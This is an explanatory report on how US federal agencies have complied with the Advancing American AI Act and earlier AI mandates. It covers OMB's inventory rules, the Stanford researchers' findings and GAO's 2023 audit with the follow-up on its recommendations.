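# How far US federal agencies have complied with the Advancing American AI Act and related AI mandates

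## What must federal agencies disclose about their AI, and who checks?

The Advancing American AI Act is a US law on how the federal government buys and uses artificial intelligence. Congress enacted it on December 23, 2022, as part of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2023. Section 7225 requires civilian agencies to keep a list of the ways they use AI and publish as much of it as other laws allow. President Trump had created this duty by executive order in December 2020, and Congress put it into statute, so a later president cannot cancel it by executive order.

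The list is called an agency's AI use case inventory. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out such laws, has issued several sets of instructions. The latest, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), defines a use case as a specific situation in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve its decisions or give the public some benefit. Each entry describes one such situation, so an agency that uses the same language model to sort complaints and to draft speeches has two use cases.

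The Department of Veterans Affairs' 2025 AI inventory includes a "VA VoiceBot for Call Center Modernization" (Government Executive, 2026). The department classed the voicebot as high-impact, OMB's label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB asks more questions about uses with this label.

### How the duty grew

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on December 3, 2020. Section 5 required each agency to inventory its current and planned "non-classified and non-sensitive" AI use cases every year, share the inventory with other agencies within 60 days of finishing it, and publish it within 120 days. Agencies also had to check the AI they were already using against the order's principles, such as accuracy, security and traceability, and then write plans to make each application comply or retire it.

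The AI in Government Act followed on December 27, 2020. It gave OMB 270 days to issue a memorandum on how agencies should buy and use AI. Each agency then had 180 days to post either a plan for following the memorandum or a written statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. The Act does not require AI inventories, which are separate from these compliance plans, and an agency can have one without the other. OMB's memorandum, M-24-10, was due in September 2021 and came out in March 2024.

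In the meantime, Congress had passed the Advancing American AI Act, and in October 2023 President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI safety with more than 100 requirements for agencies, including one on the inventories. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) cited both the Biden order and the Act, and replaced the inventory instructions agencies had been following under the 2020 order.

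The Biden order lasted about fifteen months. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, and a second order that month called for a revision of M-24-10, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). OMB Director Russell Vought issued the replacement, M-25-21, on April 3, 2025. The inventory requirement remained because the Act and the 2020 order also imposed it, and both were still in force.

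### Section 7225, step by step

The official text of the Act sits as a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. Congress addressed section 7225 to the director of OMB. Within 60 days of enactment (late February 2023), and continuously for five years after that, the director must require the head of each agency to do the following:

1. Prepare and maintain an inventory of the agency's AI use cases, including current and planned uses.
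2. Share the inventory with other agencies, as far as is practicable and lawful.
3. Make the inventory available to the public, in a manner the director chooses and within the same limits.

The Act's disclosure requirement reaches agencies through OMB, so an agency that publishes nothing violates OMB's instructions directly and the Act only indirectly. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, the 2026 audit of the Small Business Administration, accordingly warns of "noncompliance with OMB guidance implementing the Advancing American AI Act."

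Section 7225 does not apply to the Department of Defense, and nothing in the Act applies to the intelligence agencies. Otherwise, the Act covers more agencies than the 2020 order did. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, points out that the Act's definition of an agency includes the independent regulatory agencies (such as the Securities and Exchange Commission), which the order had left out. The Act created a new duty for those agencies.

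An agency may withhold information that other law and policy protect, and the Act names privacy and sensitive law enforcement and national security information. The 2020 order limited the inventory itself to non-sensitive uses, but the Act has agencies list their use cases without that limit and applies the exceptions only when they share or publish the list.

In Section 7225, Congress did not specify what an entry must contain, set a yearly publication date or impose a penalty. OMB "is encouraged", but not required, to arrange a single online directory of every agency's uses. A slow agency could also cite the phrase "to the extent practicable" to justify a delay, though it is hard to see how the phrase could excuse publishing nothing at all.

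The statutory duty to inventory AI use cases runs through 2027, according to GAO's 2026 audit. The wording leaves the exact end date unclear, because five years from enactment ends in December 2027 and five years from the 60-day mark ends in February 2028. OMB's rule, in which Vought told agencies to inventory their use cases "at least annually," sets no end date, and neither does the 2020 order. If Congress does nothing, the inventories can continue after the statute lapses, but only for as long as the White House wants them, and its earlier guidance, M-24-10, lasted barely a year.

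The rest of the Act mostly covers buying and trying out AI. OMB had to develop a way to ensure AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data, and update it every two years. It also had to choose four new uses of AI that link scattered government data, start piloting them within a year, and brief Congress on the results. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to issue its own policies on acquiring and using AI.

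### What an agency has to report

The Act leaves the content of an inventory to OMB, which sets it in yearly reporting guidance. For AI in everyday office tools, the 2025 guidance only requires an agency to certify which of twenty common uses it has, such as transcribing meetings, generating code and unlocking a phone by face recognition. OMB reasons that listing every instance would be impracticable, but that the statute does not let agencies leave these uses out entirely. The 2020 order had exempted AI inside products such as word processors. Agencies must list every other use individually, as well as any high-impact use, even if it involves everyday office tools.

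Agencies must report uses at four stages: pre-deployment (in development or being bought), pilot (including small trials), deployed, and retired. They must list a retired use in the first inventory after they drop it, and can then remove it. OMB's 2024 rule was stricter, requiring agencies to keep retired uses on the list and mark them as no longer in use. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* describes a case that shows why such a rule is useful. The FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 one. That alone does not prove a breach, because an agency could lawfully remove a use that no longer met the criteria for inclusion. But a reader of the 2024 list could not tell whether the FBI had stopped using the tool.

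The list excludes AI in national security systems or intelligence agencies, and AI for basic or applied research. The research exception does not cover research meant to produce a tool for the agency's own use, or AI that already has a significant influence on decisions about individuals. In doubtful cases, OMB wants agencies to "err on the side of inclusion."

Each entry includes the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its stage, who built or sold it, the data behind it, and whether it involves personal information. Agencies must answer further questions about high-impact uses in full deployment. Once the voicebot was fully deployed, Veterans Affairs would have to state whether it had tested the system beforehand, completed an impact assessment and obtained an independent review, and whether people harmed by an outcome can appeal. Most of these questions are multiple-choice, so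 a reader can learn that a test took place but not how it went.

FedScoop compared the 2025 questions with those of 2024 and found the form similar but shorter. OMB no longer asks whether people are told that they are dealing with AI, whether they can opt out, whether the tool can act without human intervention, or whether it performs markedly worse for some demographic groups. It now asks for the vendor's name.

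OMB's rules on withholding are tighter than the Act's. An agency may remove from the public version what it could refuse to release under the Freedom of Information Act. It may not remove a use merely because the public never deals with it, or to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. If only one detail is sensitive, the agency may remove only that detail. But disclosure about withheld uses has weakened since 2024, when agencies had to publish aggregate figures on them. The 2025 guidance calls for a public count only where a withheld use also has a waiver from OMB's risk rules, so readers of a 2025 inventory usually cannot tell how many entries are missing.

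OMB also postponed the 2025 deadlines. Agencies originally had to send their inventories to OMB by November 4 and publish them by December 2, and FedScoop reported that the November date fell within that autumn's government shutdown. OMB moved the deadlines to December 22, 2025 and January 28, 2026. An agency that uses no AI must still tell OMB so and post a notice on its website.

### Who checks

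OMB is the first to see the inventories, and it checks them against its list of required fields. This review will catch a field left blank, but it is much less likely to catch an AI use that the agency never entered. Finding those missing uses requires someone to look inside the agency.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, can check whether agencies comply. It takes requests from members of Congress, as with the 2026 audit of the Small Business Administration, and can also start work on the authority of its head, the Comptroller General. Its staff read internal documents, interview officials and compare what they find with the legal requirements. GAO sends the audited agency a draft for comment, then publishes its report with recommendations, which the agency may accept or reject. GAO treats each recommendation as open until it is satisfied that the agency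 has carried it out.

GAO cannot order an agency to act. After publishing its recommendations, it relies mainly on waiting and publicity. In June 2026, for example, the Comptroller General wrote to the head of the Small Business Administration about recommendations that deserved high priority. That letter, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), also reports that agencies across the government had implemented 77 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, a respectable rate for nonbinding advice. GAO also records that OMB officials declined to meet its staff while it was compiling its 2025 list of federal AI requirements, and that OMB did not respond to a request for comments on the draft.

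Congress can require an agency to follow a GAO recommendation by passing a law. H.R. 8664, a House bill, would do that for the Small Business Administration, according to the text on Congress Docket. The bill would be largely unnecessary if GAO could impose the requirement itself.

Each inspector general is an independent auditor and investigator inside one agency, and reports to both Congress and the agency's head. Much of the job has nothing to do with AI. The Small Business Administration (SBA) Office of Inspector General's *Spring 2026 Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), for example, is largely about catching fraudsters and recovering stolen money. But Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reported that the same office had called on the SBA to set up an AI governance board and better classify its high-impact AI uses. Like GAO, an inspector general can recommend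 such changes but cannot impose them.

Section 7224(c) of the Act gave the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to identify the training and investment that the office's staff needed to understand AI systems and how to audit them. This task prepares the office for auditing, but nothing in the Act directs this inspector general, GAO, or anyone else to audit the inventories. Whether an agency is ever checked therefore depends on what members of Congress ask for and what auditors choose to examine.

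Members of the public have less power to enforce these requirements. The 2020 order expressly creates no right enforceable against the government, and Vought wrote that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public either.

### Which study tested which rule

Much of the evidence on compliance comes from three studies, which did not all measure compliance with the same law. In late 2022, Stanford University researchers searched for the documents agencies had to produce under the two mandates of 2020 and EO 13859, a 2019 order on AI leadership. GAO's government-wide audit of December 2023 examined inventories for fiscal year 2022, which ended before Congress passed the Act. Gaps in those inventories are evidence about compliance with the executive order that required them, but they cannot show a breach of section 7225. Only GAO's audit of the Small Business Administration measured compliance with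 the Act.

| Study | Mandates it tested | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford study (2022–23) | EO 13859, EO 13960 and the AI in Government Act | Late 2022 |
| GAO, government-wide audit (December 2023) | Executive orders including EO 13960, the AI in Government Act, and OMB guidance | Inventories for fiscal year 2022; audit published December 2023 |
| GAO, audit of the Small Business Administration (May 2026) | The Advancing American AI Act, with OMB's memoranda and reporting guidance | Audit work from September 2024 to May 2026 |

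## What did Stanford researchers find when they looked for the required documents?

In late 2022, Stanford University researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched for public proof that federal agencies had carried out the AI mandates of 2019 and 2020. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), they report that they could confirm only about a quarter of the requirements they checked. They also found no AI inventory from nearly half of the agencies they had independent reason to think used AI.

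They had released an earlier version, the white paper *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, through Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It came out on December 20, 2022, three days before Congress enacted the Advancing American AI Act.

### Forty-five requirements

The researchers collected every instruction to a federal body, such as "shall publish" or "shall review", from EO 13859, EO 13960 and the AI in Government Act. EO 13859 covers AI research, access to government data, training for workers and the regulation of private companies' AI, so many of these instructions have nothing to do with inventories.

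The researchers sorted the requirements by deadline. "Time-boxed" requirements obliged agencies to produce something by a set date, such as a report within 90 days. "Open-ended" ones required a document or result but set no date. "Ongoing" ones required agencies to keep pursuing or considering something, often without producing anything an outsider could inspect.

The researchers classified each requirement as implemented, not implemented or "not known" as of November 23, 2022. They marked it as implemented if they found the required product, even a late one, or strong public evidence that the work was under way. They marked it as not implemented if the deadline had passed with no public sign of the product, or if public information strongly suggested that nobody had done the work. They used "not known" where agencies had no duty to report publicly or the evidence was unclear. They resolved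 doubtful cases in the agencies' favor.

| Mandate | Requirements | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO 13859 | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| EO 13960 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 26 (58%) | 7 (16%) |

These counts come from the conference paper's appendices. The main text lists 11 requirements as implemented, but only 12 would match the 27 percent printed beside that number. The main summary table also swaps its outer column headings, so the AI in Government Act appears to be the best-implemented mandate when it was the worst.

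Both versions lead with the statement that fewer than 40 percent of the requirements could be verified. This is true but imprecise, since the figure was 27 percent. Readers could also easily take it to mean that agencies ignored the other 60 percent, but the researchers classed only seven requirements as not implemented.

Two central offices were responsible for four of those seven failures. OMB had not issued its guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, or a public roadmap of the AI policies it planned to write. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets personnel rules for the civil service, had not sent Congress a plan for a federal AI job category, and had not created the category or estimated how many AI workers agencies needed. A fifth failure followed from OMB's delay, since agencies could not post plans for complying with guidance OMB had not issued. The agencies themselves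 were responsible for the other two. Most had not published plans for regulating AI, and many had not published inventories.

Some of the 12 successes were very late. A report on cloud computing for AI research reached the president about 16 months after its deadline, and OMB was about as late with a memorandum on regulating AI.

### Plans for regulating AI

That memorandum triggered one of the two duties the researchers examined agency by agency. EO 13859 required agencies with the power to regulate AI to publish a plan by May 17, 2021. OMB's template covered their legal authorities, the information they collected about AI from the businesses they regulate, the barriers they saw, and any rules they were considering. These regulatory plans are separate from the compliance plans under the AI in Government Act, which cover an agency's own use of AI.

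Eighteen months after the deadline, Lawrence and colleagues found plans from five of 41 agencies and none from the other 36 (88 percent). The five plans varied a lot. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI, 32 collections of AI-related information and four planned regulatory actions.

The count of 41 agencies is an estimate, because the order applied to agencies that a White House committee would identify, and the researchers could not find a list. They asked a member of the committee and got no answer, so they counted the cabinet-level agencies with regulatory powers, 19 independent regulatory agencies and the US Agency for International Development. Some of these, such as the Federal Maritime Commission, may never have been required to produce a plan, so the true failure rate could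 be lower than 88 percent. But the Department of Transportation, whose sub-agencies regulate the safety of aircraft and cars, also had no plan.

### Inventories

EO 13960 applied to far more agencies. The researchers started with 278 agencies listed in a directory by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. They removed defunct agencies and exempt ones, such as the military, the intelligence agencies and the independent regulators, which left 220.

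The researchers looked for each agency's inventory at the web address suggested in official guidance, through Google, through the agency's own search engine, and in the collection on AI.gov. Agencies had to submit their first inventories by March 22, 2022, and the order gave them another 120 days to publish, so an agency that met both deadlines would have had its inventory online by that July.

The share without an inventory depends heavily on which agencies one counts:

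| Agencies counted | No inventory, counting sub-agencies separately | No inventory, counting parent agencies only |
|---|---|---|
| All that the order appeared to cover | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| Those with more than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Those with known AI uses | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The figures for all agencies are the weakest evidence of noncompliance. A sub-agency passed only if its parent's inventory included at least one of its AI uses. The Justice Department's inventory listed uses at the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration but at none of its 12 other sub-agencies in the sample, so those 12 counted as failures. Some of them may have had no AI to list, and neither the order nor the guidance said whether an agency without AI had to post anything.

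Compliance was much higher among the 22 large agencies subject to both EO 13960 and the Chief Financial Officers Act, a 1990 law on financial management. Seventeen of them (77 percent) had posted either an inventory or a notice that they had no AI to report. The same study can therefore be cited for a failure rate or a compliance rate of about three quarters, depending on which agencies are counted.

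### Checking inventories against known AI

The comparison in the table's last row is the most useful because it covers only agencies where machine learning had already been found, so they could not say they had nothing to report. It relies on a 2020 report to ACUS that Ho also co-wrote. That team searched for machine learning at 142 agencies between January and August 2019 and found 157 uses at 64 of them. EO 13960 covered 49 of the 64, and 23 of the 49 had no inventory in late 2022.

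The 11 parent agencies that did not publish an inventory included the Treasury, the Department of Education, the Postal Service and the SBA. (One sentence in the conference paper puts the number that did publish one at 11 of 23, but the agency-by-agency list shows 12.) The Department of Housing and Urban Development is among the 11 even though it had posted a page stating that it had no relevant AI uses. The researchers cited a 2021 news report that the department was introducing an AI platform to fight fraud in grant spending.

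The same method can also reveal gaps in existing inventories. Customs and Border Protection uses a facial recognition system called the Traveler Verification Service to match travelers' faces as they enter and leave the country. The agency had published six privacy impact assessments about its biometric entry and exit program and built a public website on the technology. The inventory of its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, listed other AI at the border agency but omitted this system. The researchers could see the omission only because they had a second list to compare with the inventory. The exception for sensitive law enforcement information is hard to apply here because the agency had already described the system publicly.

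This check can only find AI that was already publicly known, so it proves that omissions exist without showing how common they are. The 2019 search also included systems that agencies were only considering. The researchers rechecked the 23 parent agencies and could not clearly establish a reportable use at two of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the International Trade Commission. Excluding those two barely changes the result, with nine of 21 agencies (43 percent) lacking an inventory. The 2019 search counted only machine learning, while EO 13960 defined AI more broadly, so other agencies may have had reportable uses that the search missed.

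### Undone or just unpublished?

A search of public sources cannot distinguish a task that nobody did from one that an agency did without publicizing it, and Lawrence and colleagues concede that they may have missed work inside the agencies. But they argue that the mandates they examined most closely required publication, so an inventory that a determined researcher cannot find has failed at its purpose even if it exists. They add that missed deadlines matter in a field that moves as fast as AI.

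This is a good answer for the inventories and the regulatory plans, but a much weaker one for the 26 requirements in the "not known" column, many of which never called for a public document. In their own tracker, the researchers mark the duty to publish inventories as not implemented, but the duty to prepare them as not known. An agency could have compiled its list and shared it inside the government without putting it online.

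By July 2023, the Treasury, the Department of Education, the General Services Administration and the SBA had all posted an inventory or an explanation, though none had done so when the researchers first looked. Some may already have had finished lists, or the white paper may have embarrassed them into starting. The Advancing American AI Act had also become law in the meantime, so the white paper may not deserve all the credit. The researchers still counted the SBA as noncompliant because they had strong evidence that it used AI, including a 2020 news report that it used AI to process pandemic payroll loans.

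### Why agencies fell short

Lawrence and colleagues blame a lack of expertise and staff, weak leadership, and vague mandates. The evidence for vagueness is the strongest, since the researchers encountered it themselves. They could not establish which agencies had to produce a regulatory plan, whether a sub-agency should report separately from its parent, or whether an agency that reported nothing had no AI. Agencies also had wide latitude in interpreting the definition of AI. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration accounted for 36 of the 49 uses in the Commerce Department's inventory, mostly scientific research, while the border agency left out facial recognition.

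Their case on staffing is more indirect. They cite an estimate that under 2 percent of new machine learning PhD graduates went into government in 2020, compared with 60 percent into industry, but they did not compare staffing at compliant and noncompliant agencies. Larger agencies did better, which fits the staffing explanation but also fits the theory that agencies comply when the White House is watching, because OMB has closer ties to the largest ones. The researchers allow for other explanations, such as agencies not bothering with an order that a president signed weeks before leaving office.

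The researchers made three proposals. Mandates should state which agencies and sub-agencies they cover, what counts as AI, and what it means when an agency publishes nothing. Congress should fund technical expertise if a lack of capacity is the problem. Senior officials in the White House and the agencies should treat these duties as a chance to plan their use of AI, not as a formality. OMB has since addressed the uncertainty about agencies that publish nothing by requiring those without AI to post a notice.

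### The 2025 follow-up

Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), by a later team that again included Ho, examined the Biden administration's mandates. It used public data up to October 20, 2024 to check whether agencies had named a chief AI officer, published a compliance plan under M-24-10, and asked Congress for money to do the work. It did not assess inventories.

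Of 266 agencies, 80 (30 percent) had publicly named a chief AI officer. Among the 35 largest, meaning the 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act and 11 other independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees, 94 percent had done so. Of the new officers, 89 percent already had another senior job at their agency, such as chief information officer or chief data officer. Only one agency hired from outside government.

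Nineteen of the 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act posted their compliance plans by the deadline, and the other five did so within several weeks. Of the 11 other large agencies, three posted theirs on time and three more within weeks. Across the government, 55 agencies posted a plan or a written determination about their AI use.

The contents were less impressive. Of the 42 agencies that filed actual plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI and 25 reported developing guidance on generative AI, but only 14 specified safeguards and oversight for it, and nine explained how those safeguards worked. Twenty-eight named barriers to responsible use, most often a lack of money, skilled staff or technical infrastructure. This gives some support to the earlier explanation about capacity, although agencies have an incentive to tell OMB that they need more money. Yet 65 percent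 of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budget proposals, perhaps because the budget outlook was uncertain. Those that did requested an average of $270,000 for the chief AI officer's office, excluding the Defense Department's $435 million.

Stanford HAI presents the results as a big improvement, with the share of agencies that had a plan rising from 12 percent under EO 13859 to 86 percent under M-24-10. This comparison overstates the improvement because the two figures measure different things. The 12 percent refers to plans for regulating AI at 41 agencies, many of them small commissions, while the 86 percent refers to plans for using AI at 35 large agencies and also counts written determinations.

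The compliance plans allow a fairer comparison. No agency could post one until OMB issued its guidance in March 2024, and all 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act had posted theirs by that autumn. For these largest agencies, at least, the main obstacle to posting a plan had been the wait for OMB's guidance.

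## What did GAO find in 2023, and were its recommendations carried out?

GAO's auditors could also request internal documents from agencies and question the officials responsible, whereas the Stanford researchers could search only public sources. The auditors' December 12, 2023, report (GAO-24-105980) found that 20 of 23 major civilian agencies had an AI inventory, and that 15 of those 20 inventories had missing or wrong information. GAO made 35 recommendations to correct these and other failures, and agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025.

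### How GAO ran the audit

The audit began in April 2022 and covered 23 of the 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act. GAO left out the Defense Department because GAO had recently published separate reports on that department's AI. The results describe large agencies, which had done better than small ones in the Stanford search.

GAO drew 18 requirements from EO 13859, OMB's 2020 memorandum on regulating AI (M-21-06), EO 13960 and the AI in Government Act. It chose requirements that affected the whole government, covered AI in operation rather than research, did not concern classified or defense uses, and called for a clear product. Six applied to central offices such as OMB, and 12 to agencies managing their own AI. The list reflects the rules as of April 2022, eight months before Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act.

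GAO rated each requirement as fully, partially or not implemented, based on the evidence the agency provided. If an agency provided no evidence for a requirement, GAO rated that requirement as not implemented. This was stricter than the Stanford method, which gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

GAO compared agencies' fiscal year 2022 inventories with an October 2021 template from the federal Chief Information Officers Council. The template required agencies to list each use's name, the office responsible for it, a contact, a short summary, and its life-cycle stage, and to indicate whether to withhold the entry from the public. Agencies had to describe the stage as either "planned" or one of three lengths of time in production.

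This comparison can show that an entry is incomplete, but it cannot identify AI uses that an agency never entered. For example, it would not catch the absence of the border agency's facial recognition system from the Homeland Security inventory, which the Stanford researchers found.

### What the inventories contained

The 20 agencies reported 1,241 use cases. NASA (390) and the Commerce Department (285) accounted for more than half. About half of all entries were scientific, such as Commerce's software for counting seabirds in drone photographs. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA) said they had no AI uses.

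Agencies marked 888 entries as public. GAO counted the other 353 as sensitive or not disclosed, but that group includes entries where the agency left the question blank, so it is a poor measure of how much agencies chose to withhold. The Energy Department accounts for 117 of the 353, or a third, although GAO also credits it with publishing its inventory. In its reply to the audit, Energy listed the disclosure question among the fields it still had to complete.

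Only five agencies submitted complete information for every entry: the Social Security Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the National Science Foundation, and the Justice and Education Departments. They had few entries to complete, with 19 use cases among them by GAO's count and no more than six at any one agency.

The other 15 inventories had faults. Thirteen agencies left required fields blank, and nine gave a life-cycle stage that was not on the template. GAO judged that nine agencies should have left out a total of 277 research and development uses, which made up 22 percent of all entries. Four agencies had duplicate entries. Homeland Security and the State Department listed uses that they later decided were not AI, including 15 of State's 71 entries.

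The life-cycle stage shows how much these faults matter:

| Life-cycle stage reported | Entries |
|---|---|
| Planned | 516 |
| In production for less than six months | 48 |
| In production for less than one year | 57 |
| In production for more than one year | 123 |
| An answer not on the template | 151 |
| No answer | 346 |
| Total | 1,241 |

The groups add up to exactly 1,241, so they do not overlap. Of these entries, 497 (40 percent) had no valid stage. Planned uses were only 42 percent of the total, although GAO's summary describes most of the entries as planned. Agencies reported 228 uses in production (the summary gives about 200), but the true number could be much higher because a blank field does not show whether a tool is in use. Some answers outside the template, such as "exploratory", suggest that the AI was not yet in use.

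Agencies blamed staff errors and differing readings of the instructions. State had included research projects because it expected them to go into use later. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had collected its first inventory through emails and interviews, and told GAO it was switching to a single survey with clearer instructions. Some of these problems were probably specific to the first year. According to FedScoop's *Agency AI inventories not comprehensive accurate GAO reports*, Energy said better guidance had helped it produce a larger and more accurate inventory in the second year.

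### Which agencies complied

Ten of the 23 agencies met every requirement that applied to them, and 12 met some. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt from EO 13960 as an independent regulator. All 23 agencies, including the commission, had named an official responsible for AI, and 18 had published an inventory.

Agencies did much worse at planning how to bring their existing AI into line with EO 13960 or retire it. These plans were due in August 2022. Of the 20 agencies with AI to report, ten had a plan by September 2023, two had an incomplete one and eight had none. Commerce and the Interior Department told GAO that their AI already complied with the order. Four others said they were working on a plan or intended to. This was arguably the most important requirement, because it obliged agencies to act on AI that broke the order's principles, whereas an inventory only lists the AI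 they have.

GAO's count of ten fully compliant agencies is also more generous than it sounds. Its compliance table records only whether an agency prepared an inventory, as a note below the table explains, and the results on quality are in a separate table. Combining the two gives a less favorable picture:

| Compliance result | Complete inventory | Flawed inventory | No AI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
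| Met all applicable requirements (10) | Justice, National Science Foundation, Social Security | Energy, Labor, State, USAID, Veterans Affairs | Housing and Urban Development, SBA |
| Met some requirements (12) | Education, Office of Personnel Management | Agriculture, Commerce, Environmental Protection Agency, General Services Administration, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Interior, NASA, Transportation, Treasury | None |
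| Exempt (1) | None | None | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

Five of the ten had flawed inventories, and two qualified partly because they reported no AI. GAO treated the inventory requirements as not applicable to those two, although the Stanford researchers had found evidence of AI at both. ExecutiveGov reported that the SBA had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud. Only Justice, the National Science Foundation and Social Security reported using AI and had inventories without such flaws. They had 15 use cases among them. The National Science Foundation published none of its six, which it described as purely internal.

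Another reason to doubt USAID's result is that GAO's figures contradict the compliance table. The figures show 30 of USAID's 37 use cases as public, but the table marks the agency as exempt from publishing an inventory because it had identified no uses that it should make public.

### OMB's missed deadline

The ten agencies also benefited from OMB missing its own deadlines. The AI in Government Act required OMB to publish draft guidance on buying and using AI by June 25, 2021, and the final version by September 23, 2021. OMB released the draft on November 1, 2023, more than two years late, and the final memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024.

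Agencies' compliance plans were due 180 days after the final memorandum, so the delay left agencies with no deadline and nothing to base a plan on. GAO therefore marked this requirement as pending and did not count it as a failure by the agencies.

The delay also affected work that did not legally depend on the memorandum. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, told GAO it would wait for the new executive order and OMB memorandum before writing its plan under EO 13960. But agencies could make some progress without OMB. NASA, for example, had published a framework for the ethical use of AI in April 2021 and was drafting an AI policy and a handbook.

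Results at the other central offices were mixed. Commerce had written a plan for technical standards, and the General Services Administration had set up a center to help agencies adopt AI. The Office of Personnel Management had met part of one of its four requirements and all of another, which was to send Congress a plan for its work on AI jobs. It sent that plan in December 2021, but the Stanford researchers missed it in their public search and listed it as not implemented almost a year later.

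### What the agencies disputed

GAO sent the agencies a draft of its report. Of the 19 that received recommendations, ten agreed with them, three partly agreed with at least one, four took no position, and OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy each rejected one.

Veterans Affairs accepted its recommendation but denied that its data had any gaps or inaccuracies. It had entered "FDA approved" as the life-cycle stage of some AI because none of the four choices was accurate and the template had no "other" option. It also said that OMB had accepted the submission. GAO replied that, under the instructions, agencies had to pick from the list and could add comments in a separate column. GAO has the better argument, because approval by the Food and Drug Administration does not show whether the department is using a product. But the template was part of the problem, since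 it had no suitable option for medical AI.

In a second dispute, Veterans Affairs persuaded GAO to withdraw the draft's criticism that it had listed research. The council's guidance allowed research projects that produced something for the agency, such as a paper, or that the agency planned to put into use. The same exception could cover some of the 277 research entries from other agencies, though the Environmental Protection Agency accepted GAO's finding and removed its own.

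The Education Department suggested that GAO revise its findings to avoid confusion, because President Biden had signed EO 14110 while agencies were reviewing the draft. The order required OMB to update or replace the inventory guidance under EO 13960. GAO added the new order to the background but kept the recommendation, because OMB's guidance for carrying out the order was still only a proposal. Later events favored GAO's position, since EO 14110 was revoked and EO 13960 is still in force.

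GAO and the White House science office disagreed about which agencies had to write a plan for regulating AI. EO 13859 gave this duty to "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers, and a committee under the office was supposed to decide which agencies those were. The office told GAO that every agency with a member on the committee counted, which made 14 of the 23, and that these agencies should have known. It also argued that the order did not require it to notify them. GAO conceded that point but held that agencies could not be expected to know their status unless someone told them. Two agencies did not know whether they counted, and another thought it was "likely" that it did. The office had no record of notifying any agency.

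The list of 14 also helps correct the Stanford finding that 88 percent of agencies had no such plan, which assumed that about 41 agencies were covered. GAO found six implementing agencies that said they had authority to regulate AI. Health and Human Services and Justice had written plans. Agriculture, Homeland Security, Interior and Transportation had not, which is still a bad result but less extreme than Stanford's. If the science office's account is right, many of the small commissions in the Stanford count were probably never required to write a plan.

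The Office of Personnel Management objected on more practical grounds. The AI in Government Act required it to create a federal job category for AI or update an existing one, but its own study had concluded that a separate category would not suit agencies' needs. Agencies had reported AI work in 84 occupations, so the office planned to issue a guide to classifying those jobs instead. The office may be right about how to organize the jobs, but GAO cannot waive a legal requirement, and it later rejected the guide as a substitute for the job category. The office had also forecast how many AI workers agencies would need, as the law required, though it called the exercise "extremely premature". GAO later accepted that forecast.

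### What happened to the 35 recommendations

As of July 2025, 19 months after the audit, three agencies had carried out four recommendations and the other 16 had carried out none. This is the latest available count, from GAO's 2025 report on federal AI requirements.

| Recommended action | Recommendations | Carried out by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct the inventory | 15 | 0 |
| Write or finish a plan to bring AI into line with EO 13960 or retire it | 10 | 0 |
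| Write a plan for regulating AI | 4 | 1 (Transportation) |
| Carry out a central office's duties to the whole government | 6 | 3 (OMB one, Office of Personnel Management two) |
| Total | 35 | 4 |

GAO's tracking page, whose newest entries date from August 2024, already showed four recommendations closed at the same three agencies. This suggests that agencies completed nothing more in the following year. It took just three documents to close all four:

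- **Transportation:** The department sent OMB its plan for regulating AI in April 2024.
- **Office of Personnel Management:** A memorandum of February 2024 satisfied two recommendations about using temporary staff rotations to spread AI expertise.
- **OMB:** EO 14110 satisfied the recommendation to publish a roadmap of planned AI policies.

The closure of OMB's recommendation has the weakest basis. OMB had rejected the recommendation, saying the order's list of tasks and deadlines already served as a roadmap. GAO agreed in July 2024 and closed the recommendation. President Trump rescinded the order six months later, so the roadmap no longer exists, but the July 2025 count still includes the recommendation. Without that closure, agencies had carried out three of the 35.

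Even the ten agencies that accepted GAO's recommendations to them had completed only one of the 20, Transportation's plan, by July 2025.

An agency may have acted on a recommendation that GAO still lists as open. By May 2024, OMB had issued all the guidance GAO wanted except a template for agencies' plans, which it had promised to supply with the final policy. The Environmental Protection Agency said in June 2024 that it had updated its inventory, but it did not send the inventory to GAO. As of July 2024, GAO had heard nothing from Health and Human Services or Labor, so they may have made progress that GAO did not know about.

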